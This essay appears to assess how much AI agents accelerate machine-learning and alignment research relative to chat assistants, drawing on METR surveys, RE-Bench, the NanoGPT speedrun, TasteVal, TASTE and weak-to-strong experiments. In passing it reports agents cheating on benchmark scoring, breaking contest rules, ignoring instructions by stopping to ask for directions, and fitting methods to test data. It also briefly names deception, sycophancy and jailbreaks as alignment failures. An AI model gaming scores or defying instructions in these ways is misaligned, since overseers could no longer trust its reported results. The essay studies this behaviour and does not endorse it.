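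The whole field also speeds up by less than each researcher does, because experiments need computing power. Kwa cites an argument by Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is roughly labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. Multiplying labour by 2.83 would then make research about 1.77 times faster. Labour would matter more in projects that need little computing power.

Greenblatt's formula also allows a check that doesn't depend on lines of code. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, the formula implies a labour uplift of about 2.9. When METR included models from other companies,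 the pace was only 1.4 times the previous one, and the same calculation gives an uplift of about 1.7. These figures are for a later date than Kwa's and could include research that agents did largely by themselves. METR also discloses, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the figures.

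### Social scientists who use agents and those who don't

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers a survey, conducted in February and March 2026, of 1,260 economists, political scientists, sociologists and others who work with quantitative data. Of these researchers, 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That second figure was 39% among economists and 6% among public health researchers.

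The survey asked about output over the previous six months. Compared with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, agent users had:

- started about 10% more empirical projects
- posted about 75% more working papers, or roughly half a paper more per person
- submitted more grant proposals
- submitted no more new papers to journals, as far as the data show

Most people who didn't use agents had tried AI (about 76%, if all the agent users had too). The comparison is therefore closer to agents against chat assistants than to AI against no AI, and it concerns real research. Taken at face value, the gap would be 1.75 for working papers and about 1 for journal submissions.

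But the survey can't show that agents caused either result. A researcher with several projects under way has more reason to try an agent. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use one, and the comparison adjusts only for discipline, career stage and the week of the survey. If people at those universities also post more papers, agent users would post more on average even if agents had no effect.

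The timing also gives reason for doubt, because interest in Claude Code surged in late December 2025, only about two months before the survey. Many of the working papers from the previous six months must have been well advanced by then, so people who took up agents during the surge were probably already posting more. The timing could also explain why journal submissions hadn't risen, since a paper can take months to go from first draft to submission. Agents may also help more with starting projects than with final revisions. Anthropic counted papers without judging their quality, and 70% of respondents were more optimistic about AI's effect on producing publishable papers than about its effect on their field.

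The survey is the first stage of a randomised trial that gives researchers access to Claude Code. In May 2026 the trial was still running and Anthropic had published no results from it. If people in the comparison group keep using chatbots, as most already do, the trial will come close to measuring the productivity gap between chatbots and agents in real research.

### How far to trust people's estimates

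METR says its 2025 trial is the only study that compares a field experiment with a survey of the same people on the same measure. The developers perceived an uplift of 1.25, and METR measured 0.84, about two-thirds as much. Applying the same correction to the value gains of 1.4 to 2 in METR's survey would reduce them to about 0.9 to 1.3.

That correction is probably too harsh for 2026. It comes from a few experts working on familiar code, and the freelancers in the web server trial underestimated their gains. Surveys tend to report larger gains than experiments, but better AI could explain some of the difference, since most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. METR's second trial can't settle the question because of its selection effects.

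A ratio of two self-reports may be more reliable than either one alone. If people overstate their uplift by the same factor with chat assistants as with agents, the error cancels out of the productivity gap. The rise from 1.3 to 2 in METR's survey would still be a factor of 1.5 even if both figures were a third too high. But people probably overstate the benefit of agents more, because agents lead to more Cadillac tasks and it is easy to count all the time these would have taken by hand.

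## Agents working alone on machine-learning research tasks

In a benchmark, an agent works alone on a research task and a program scores the result. The score doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what they would have done without AI. Compared with a survey, a benchmark is more reliable evidence of what agents can do, but less direct evidence of how much they help researchers, because no researcher takes part.

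### One benchmark task in detail

METR's RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. An agent gets starting code, a scoring program and a time limit for each task, and METR compares its results with those of human experts. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a task in which the agent has eight hours to turn GPT-2-XL, an old language model with 1.5 billion parameters, into a better chatbot. The score is how often a judge model prefers the chatbot's answer to that of another version of GPT-2, as a fraction of all comparisons. The untrained model scores 0.615, METR's reference solution scores 0.85, and the human ceiling is 0.97.

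In the reference solution, the chatbot writes eight answers to each prompt, the judge picks a winner in a tournament, and the chatbot learns from the winners. One training step covers 2,048 prompts and takes about 40 minutes of judging and ten minutes of GPU time, so eight hours allow only six to ten attempts.

One agent measured its starting score after 6.9 minutes and had written a new training method by 10.5 minutes, when a person would probably still have been reading the code. But this head start is shorter than one training step. After that, an agent and a person wait equally long for each result, so progress depends on what they choose to try next.

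That may help explain RE-Bench's original 2024 results. Agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but experts did better when both had more time.

Agents have improved a lot since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates from METR's published logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 3% of runs, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. The exact figure for Opus 4.6 is 0.9744, which would match 38 successes in 39 runs.

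These are pass rates, with a pass mark based on how long people take on average to reach a given score. A rate of 97% doesn't mean the agent's work was 97% as good as the best human work. A run that barely passes counts as much as one that beats every expert, and a near miss counts as zero. In one collection of earlier runs on the chatbot task, the best agent scored 0.8184, 87% of the way from the starting score to the reference. If the pass mark were 0.85, that run would count as zero.

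### Newer tests

Opus 4.6 passes RE-Bench nearly every time, so the benchmark's pass mark can no longer distinguish between the best models. AI companies run similar tests internally, but on a modest scale. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic has agents optimize a model on ordinary processors, while OpenAI gives them a small language-model training task with one GPU for less than a day.

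Vals AI, an independent evaluator, has tested 27 models on four harder tasks. Its *Vals RSI Index*, updated in October 2026, gives each agent 12 to 30 hours and compares its result with a reference. For the first two tasks in the table, a lower result is better.

| Task | Start | Reference | Best agent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia (bits per byte) | 2.92 | 1.244 | 1.251 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
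| Train a small language model (bits per byte) | 1.370 | 0.850 | 0.823 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Improve an AI judge (agreement with the correct grades) | 50% | 93.6% | 81.5% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Train a model to do financial analysis (accuracy) | 35.4% | 59.4% | 44.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The best agent beat the reference only on the second task, where the reference comes from a 2019 paper. That is impressive for a day's unsupervised work, but it doesn't show that the agent would beat a specialist who knows today's methods. On the last task, only seven of the 27 models improved the model they started with, and 18 made it worse.

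The two tasks on which agents did badly are more like alignment research than the other two are. To improve a judge, an agent has to find out why another model makes mistakes and then check that the fix works on new cases. GPT-6 Astra chose a judge that looked good in development but did poorly on new cases. Compression and pretraining give clearer feedback, because every change raises or lowers one number.

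### How much human work an agent can replace

None of these scores measures how much human effort an agent saves. In July 2026, METR proposed a way to measure this in money, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

To calculate it, let *A*(*E*) be the percentage improvement an agent achieves after spending *E* dollars, and let *c* be the cost of a 1% improvement by people. For the same money, people would achieve *E*/*c*. The horizon is the budget *E*\* at which the two are equal:

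*A*(*E*\*) = *E*\*/*c*

On a graph of improvement against spending, human progress is roughly a straight line. The agent's curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as the agent runs out of the kinds of improvement it can find. The horizon is the point where the two cross. If agents no longer run out of ideas sooner than people do, the two may never cross, in which case the measure no longer applies.

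METR estimated how much human work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half by March 2026. METR asked two leading contributors about the time they spent on six of their records. Those six took about 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster. METR also used a language model to estimate the work behind the other records, and raised those estimates because the model's estimates were lower than the contributors'. Overall, each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

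The true time per record may be much higher. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or roughly 28 hours for each of 18 records. Including those hours would about double the estimate for this person, and would still leave out the work behind any published papers that contributors drew on.

METR then let agents built on six models work on the speedrun for up to five days, at up to $10,000 each. Training times vary by chance from run to run, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, so $3,300 spent on either the agent or a person bought an improvement of about 1.3% (3,300/2,500). For GPT-5.5, the horizon was $2,300 and the improvement about 0.9%.

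The horizon doesn't measure how much an agent saves, because at that point a person would have achieved the same result for the same money. Suppose an agent finds the first 1% for $1,000, which is $1,500 less than human labour would have cost, and then spends another $2,300 on a further 0.32%. People could have achieved that second part for $800, so the extra $1,500 cancels the earlier saving. A sensible user would stop the agent before the horizon and return to human work.

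These horizons depend heavily on how much people would need to spend for each 1%. If that were only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The horizons also don't account for the quality of the ideas. The contest's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these account for only 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer described most of the changes as fiddling with settings that would be less useful for other models, though one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, was good engineering.

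The best agent here replaced only about three days of one person's work on a project that has taken people an estimated 1,650 hours. METR's setup kept 32 GPUs available throughout, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A more economical setup would save more money, but METR doubts that agents would find many more improvements with it.

### Two opposite results from the NanoGPT speedrun

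Prime Intellect, an AI company, got much further on another track of the same contest. Contestants in this track may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model during training) and related settings, and the winner is whoever reaches the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on it for two weeks. The agent using Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

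The same month, the company Intology released NanoGPT-Bench, which measures how much agents can recover of the progress humans made on the speedrun over five months. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that the better of the two models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 9.3%.

| | Prime Intellect | NanoGPT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What agents work on | Optimizer and related settings | Speed of pretraining |
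| Compute | About 14,000 H200 GPU hours, 10,000 runs | Fixed H100 budget |
| Comparison | Latest human record | Five months of human progress |
| Best result | 2% fewer steps than the record | 9.3% of the progress recovered |

The difference is partly due to the tasks. A long search through many settings works well for tuning an optimizer, but the main speedrun also rewards new model architectures and faster GPU code. Compute matters too. Few researchers could give an agent 14,000 GPU hours for one question, and the two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

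Access to other people's ideas was probably even more important. Prime Intellect's agents could read past records and new submissions as they arrived. Contra-Muon, a method central to the final result, came from a human submission that the agent found only because the researchers had restarted Claude. The agents recovered 112% of human progress, measured from the initial target of 3,500 steps to the human record of 2,990, but largely by combining what people had already discovered. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the same agents failed to improve on the baseline. NanoGPT-Bench would be pointless if agents could read the records they were supposed to match, so its 9.3% is closer to a measure of what they can work out themselves.

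Prime Intellect's setup is closer to how alignment researchers would use an agent, because they can read each other's papers. The team intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when agents broke the rules or spent too long on one method. Claude repeatedly stopped to ask for directions, despite its instructions, and sat idle for about 22 hours in the first run.

Newer models need less compute. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best results from 153 later runs with 18 models. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days on eight H200s, or about 1,700 GPU hours, an eighth of what the earlier agents used. Judging by the leaderboard's percentages, it started at about 3,290 steps. It was at 3,010 after the first day, so about half of the improvement came that day and the rest took more than a week. Some of the gain over earlier models could come from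 memorized results, since METR found that recent models can name specific speedrun records from memory.

People have also submitted agents' work to the main contest. Four of the 77 records METR counted up to March 2026 credit an AI agent along with a person. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% for three of them. The six human records in METR's interviews averaged 1.6%, so the agents' contributions were of ordinary size. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but the agent credited on the fourth record found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the program ignore one of its settings.

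### The same model without the ability to run code

The most useful comparison for judging a restriction to non-agentic AI would be between an agent and the same model answering in text. RE-Bench and the speedrun seem to have no such baseline, but some exist for similar work.

The closest study is *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which used 29 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions in which contestants train models to make predictions. In the chat condition, the model received a description of the task and a summary of the data, and had to reply with a complete script. A program ran the script and, if it crashed, sent the error back to the model, which tried again until a script worked. In the agent condition, the same model could look through the data and test and fix its code by itself. In each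 condition, the model had six hours and produced one submission.

Moving from chat to an agent improved results more than any other change that Brilliantov and colleagues tried, including search strategies and teams of agents. The frontier models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did far better as agents, and even the much smaller Gemma 4 improved. The chat condition was like working with a researcher who pastes in errors but offers no ideas and never answers the model's questions about the data, so a real researcher would probably get more out of chat.

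Brilliantov and colleagues also compared their best agent with MLEvolve, a system in which the model only writes scripts, while an outer program runs them and prompts the model for fixes and improvements. The tasks came from NatureBench, where the aim is to beat results published in Nature-family journals. With GLM 5.2, the agent succeeded on 21.7% of tasks and MLEvolve on 10.8%. A restriction on agents might well rule out MLEvolve too, since it acts on the model's output automatically. However, a person could follow the same procedure by hand, though more slowly.

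Other fields show both smaller and much larger differences. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested models on 17 programming tasks from engineering mechanics, with and without the ability to run code. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On a set of 72 problems, agents solved 36 to 45 with all their tools. When they couldn't run Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved four and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved one.

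| Test | Model | Text only | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering code, at least one of three attempts correct | Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 96.5% | 1.07 |
| Engineering code, all three attempts correct | Claude Opus 5 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 1.17 |
| NatureBench, with a program running the scripts | GLM 5.2 | 10.8% | 21.7% | 2.0 |
| NatureBench, with a program running the scripts | Kimi K3 | 11.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 |
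| Lean, 72 problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | At least 36 | At least 9 |

The ratio is small when the first draft is usually right, as it was in the statistical programming tests by Galiani and colleagues. In the engineering tests, some models did worse as agents. The ratio is very large in Lean because one wrong detail invalidates a whole proof, and the checker reports exactly where the problem is. Research code is somewhere in between. Much of it runs after a few corrections, but finding a good method takes many rounds of experiments.

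None of the text-only conditions included a person to run the code and report back. At two minutes of copying per run, the figure used earlier, a researcher would spend 20 minutes over a whole day on ten attempts at the RE-Bench chatbot task. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

Researchers could avoid much of that labour without an agent by asking a chat assistant for one script that tries hundreds of settings overnight, or for many ideas at once. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 proposed 50 ideas for training a NanoGPT model and implemented them itself. The best one lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.237. A person could run such a batch with little extra effort if the code worked the first time. But a batch can't change direction halfway through, and the longest agent runs improved mostly by building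 on earlier results.

### Why an agent's score is not a researcher's uplift

Automatic scoring can overstate how useful an agent's work is. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed code that had passed a benchmark's tests and would have rejected much of it. Cheating makes the scores even less certain. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

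Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of eight agent runs on the speedrun. Of the results that agents took for improvements, only 16% beat the best so far, but agents built on 91%. Hamdi and colleagues studied 249 cases in which an agent submitted incorrect engineering code, and found that in 28.5% the agent's own tests contained the same mistake as the code. When separate agents wrote the code and the tests, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 77.1% to 88.8%. A researcher would catch some of these errors, but doing so would take time that no benchmark measures.

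Claude Fable 5.2's attempts at the four Vals tasks cost $1,536 in total, about as much as ten hours of a researcher's time at METR's rate of $150 an hour. That is cheap if the result replaces a week of work. But if agents run experiments on GPUs that colleagues need, the research those colleagues can't do offsets part of the agents' output. Someone with a chat assistant would run fewer experiments and leave more GPUs for others, so the productivity gap should be smaller where GPUs are scarce.

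Working alone can also make agents look less useful than they are. An agent that fails every task might still leave each one so nearly finished that a researcher could complete it in minutes. A remark from a researcher, such as "that baseline is broken", can save an agent days of wasted runs. Agents can also look more useful than they are if the tasks they do perfectly take up little of a researcher's week.

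METR would like to measure a third curve, for people working with an agent, but considers the experiment difficult to organise. Adding a fourth curve, for people working with a chat assistant, would test the productivity gap directly. If a 1% improvement on the speedrun cost $1,000 with an agent and $1,500 with a chat assistant, the gap would be 1.5, regardless of what either AI could do alone.

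## Tests that separate research judgment from carrying out experiments

If researchers had to give up AI agents, a chat assistant could still suggest experiments and interpret the results, as long as someone else ran them. How much they would lose therefore depends partly on how much of an AI's value to research lies in its judgment. Benchmarks in which one agent does everything can't measure the value of judgment separately, because a low score could come from a bad idea or a bug.

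### An adviser and a coder

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, split the work between two AIs. The model under test, the Researcher, chooses experiments and interprets the results but never writes or runs experiment code. A second AI, the Coder, does that. The Coder is always the same agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each round has four steps:

1. The Researcher describes an experiment in ordinary language. An AI monitor rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder.
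2. The Coder writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and scores the result.
3. The Coder reports what happened, without conclusions or suggestions. A second monitor checks the report.
4. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next.

The rounds continue until the run has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they describe one task that they left out of the test. In it, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text in all nine well. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing, as a baseline for later choices.

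For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, with at least two experts on each task. They were paid to read up on the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Models are compared with the best human attempt at each task, so a model has to do better than a typical expert to match the human standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. When two runs end at different scores, the multiplier is calculated at the lower score. A second measure compares final scores regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

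| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best human expert | 1 | | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 | 44 |

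At a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 would need about 17 GPU hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. But its final scores were only 14% higher, because further gains become harder to find. The saved GPU hours help someone who wants a known result quickly, but anyone who will use the whole budget anyway benefits mainly from the higher scores.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

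The models' judgment still had weaknesses. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. A researcher who took a model's advice could easily add this check, but TasteVal did not test people and models working together.

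### If a person ran the experiments

TasteVal changes who gives the advice and keeps the execution the same. Measuring the productivity gap requires keeping the adviser the same and changing how the experiments are run. Jaffe and Sherburn made one comparison of this kind, in which Opus 4.8 did both jobs as a single agent. The single agent's multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when Opus 4.8 advised a separate Coder. Splitting the roles did not appear to weaken the model, but the ratio of the second multiplier to the first is 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so splitting them could still lower the multiplier by nearly a third. The single agent cost about half as much to run.

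This result doesn't show that a chat assistant would do as well as an agent. The Coder is a capable agent that can debug a program for hours, and a restriction to non-agentic AI would rule it out. The Researcher also works through many rounds on its own, searching the web, keeping notes, and starting and canceling experiments. A typical run lasted 48 hours.

But the Researcher may not need all of those tools. Jaffe and Sherburn gave GPT-4 and some other older models a simpler format, in which the model sees the task and the results so far and replies with the next experiment. A person could relay those messages through an ordinary chat window. In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 did equally well with this format and with the full set of tools. Both did far worse than the experts, though, so the newest models might lose more by working without the full set.

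Suppose a researcher replaced the Coder and used a chat assistant to write the code. If the researcher ran the same experiments and returned equally good reports, the compute multiplier would stay the same, because it measures only GPU time. But the work would take longer. With 24 experiments in 40 GPU hours, each takes about 1.7 hours. Someone working eight hours a day might start five a day, leaving the last to run overnight, and would need a full working week for what the two AIs finish in two days.

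The advice would be just as good, but the researcher's labour in following it would cost more than everything else. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including both AIs and the GPU. If the researcher spent an hour on each of the 24 experiments, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for their experts, the labour would add about $2,900, about ten times the cost of the whole automated run.

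A person could also change the quality of the work. Busy researchers might paste in a single score when the Coder would have supplied loss curves and a table for each language, which would give the model less information. But they would also see the code and the data, so they might notice a corrupted file, or recognise that a proposed experiment can't answer the question before using GPU time on it.

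On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used for feedback, so models had to build their own tests of progress, as alignment researchers often do. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score when they worked, so the lower figures understate how models would compare with people under the same conditions.

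### Advice before any results

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem to solve. Alignment researchers must also choose which problems to work on, often long before any experiment can show whether the choice was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from 50 proposals, in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

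Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time. These scores came from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher, and often a different person scored each proposal in a pair. In the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other model was clearly better than chance. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computing power for reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the remaining pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to prefer the more direct answer despite instructions not to. Each model's accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so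 TASTE is better at showing that models trail the researchers than at ranking the models.

Opus 5 did slightly better than the best experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 1.29, but was near chance on TASTE. These results can both be right. In TasteVal, a bad first idea uses an hour or two of GPU time, and the report helps the model choose a better one. In TASTE, the model has to choose between two proposals of about 280 words without seeing any results.

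The tests also define success differently. TasteVal scores what the experiments achieved, while TASTE scores agreement with experts who didn't know how the projects would turn out. The most common reason those experts disagreed, in 23% of cases, was that they had different expectations about facts such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle some of those disputes, and might show that the majority was wrong.

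One objection to TASTE is that neither people nor models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Researchers had 90 minutes to read and score about 15 proposals, then an hour to discuss them, or roughly ten minutes per proposal. Models reasoned for a few thousand tokens at most and could not confer with each other. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the result shows models doing worse than people who have discussed the proposals, which is a higher standard than one person's first impression.

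The time pressure in TASTE matters less for measuring how useful quick advice is, since researchers often ask a chat assistant for a first opinion. But a restriction on agents would still allow long conversations in which the model reads the relevant papers and answers objections, so TASTE may understate what a chat assistant could contribute to choosing a project.

Tests in other fields also find that models have trouble making decisions without feedback. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents real records from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked for the next step. Opus 5.5 met 40.5% of the grading criteria and GPT-6 Astra met 40.8%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The grading follows what the laboratory decided, so a good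 alternative could lose marks. A researcher who can supply the hint may also get much more out of a model than these scores suggest.

A model's choice of research questions may be harder to test than its study designs. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes a test in which models proposed studies of American politics and graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Graders usually preferred the research designs of 2026 models to Snyder's, but they mostly preferred Snyder's questions. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so there may be no stable standard for models to meet. Alignment researchers have a similar problem when they disagree about which risks matter most.

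### How the cost of execution changes the value of advice

Advice that looks good can fail in practice, and finding out can take a lot of time. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out a project idea from either a human expert or an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the idea came from.

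| Overall score out of 10 | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from human experts | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Ideas from AI | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, though the difference in final scores could be due to chance. Early ratings were mostly poor predictors of the final ones, which also weakens the case for treating expert preferences, as in TASTE, as the correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and the researchers were not allowed to substantially change the proposed methods. Someone using a chat assistant could drop a failing idea after a week and ask for a better one.

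A researcher who needs 103 hours to test an idea has time for only a few mistakes. If a test takes an hour, the researcher can try 100 ideas in about the same time and keep the best, so even an adviser that is usually wrong is useful. Better predictions would reduce the need for testing. In another part of TasteVal, models predicted experiments' scores from descriptions of the experiments and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the limit set by chance variation.

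Making experiments easier to run also improves a model's research advice. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* compared two ways of getting 240 ideas for faster pretraining from GPT-5. GPT-5 found better methods when it proposed the ideas in three batches and saw the results of earlier batches than when it proposed the same number without feedback. A chat assistant could learn from those results too, since a person could paste two sets of them into a chat in a few minutes, but implementing the 240 ideas would take a person weeks.

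A simple calculation shows what this means for the productivity gap. Let *J* be the hours a researcher spends on work that takes equally long with either tool, such as choosing the question and checking the conclusions. Let *n* be the number of experiments, and *h*<sub>C</sub> and *h*<sub>A</sub> the researcher's active hours per experiment with a chat assistant and with an agent. If both give equally good advice and the researcher's time is the limit,

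gap = (*J* + *n h*<sub>C</sub>) / (*J* + *n h*<sub>A</sub>)

The table assumes that *J* is 20 hours and that each experiment takes five minutes of the researcher's time with an agent.

| Experiments | Researcher's time per experiment with chat | Productivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 minutes | 1.0 |
| 24 | 30 minutes | 1.5 |
| 24 | 2 hours | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2 hours | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 hours | 1.3 |

The productivity gap between chat assistants and agents is largest for projects with many experiments that are tedious to set up. It is small for projects with a few long training runs, where good advice can save days of computing whether a person or an agent runs the commands. Better judgment also narrows the gap, because a model that reaches the answer in ten experiments instead of 24 leaves less work for an agent to take over.

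Researchers restricted to chat could also batch their experiments or skip the least promising ones, so the gap in the value of their work would usually be smaller than it appears in the table. Skipping experiments is safest when the adviser can predict which ones will fail. The adviser is least likely to manage this on hard-to-score safety questions, so researchers would lose more there by running fewer experiments.

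## Alignment research carried out by agents

Some alignment problems do have a score. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic and researchers in its fellows program gave agents such problems, and the agents got better results than experienced people. But the people worked under very different conditions, so the studies are stronger evidence of what agents can do than of how much researchers would lose by using chat assistants instead.

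### A strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. A good training method makes the strong model more accurate than the weak one.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let *W* be the weak model's accuracy, *S* the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and *C* the accuracy it would reach with correct labels. Then

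PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6% accuracy, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes how two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the task of judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. They trained models in separate workspaces, sent predictions to a scoring server, and shared their findings and code. The work cost about $18,000 in model use and training.

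The human effort may have cost about as much as the agents' work. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which comes to $16,800 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. But the agents worked seven times as many hours, and they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones.

One of the simplest agent-devised methods described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) first trains the strong model on the half of the examples where the weak model is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, about three times the human result. A researcher with a chat assistant could probably write the code in an hour. Finding out which of many plausible ideas works takes much longer, because a single training run could take up to two hours.

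The agents could submit predictions any number of times, so they were partly choosing methods by their results on the test data. The 0.97 result is therefore probably somewhat too high. Results on new tasks are a better guide to how well the methods work. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

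The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved performance by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied it too crudely, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. They also think that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. If so, part of the search must be repeated for each new model, which would take little of a researcher's time with agents but a lot with a chat assistant.

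### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, one at a time. The problems included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training). The agents worked on fixing these problems in small models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

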